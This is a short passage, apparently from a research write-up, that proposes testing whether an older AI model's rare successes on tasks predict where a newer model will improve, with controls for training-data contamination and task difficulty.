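Researchers could test the forecast directly by recording how often an older model solves each task, then giving a newer model the same tasks with the same scaffold and token budget. If any-of-N scores are informative, the newer model should do much better on tasks the older one solved once or twice in 100 attempts than on those it never solved. The researchers would have to keep the tasks out of the newer model's training data. They would also need to compare the forecast with a simpler one, such as one based on how long each task takes a person, because tasks with rare successes may just be the easier ones.
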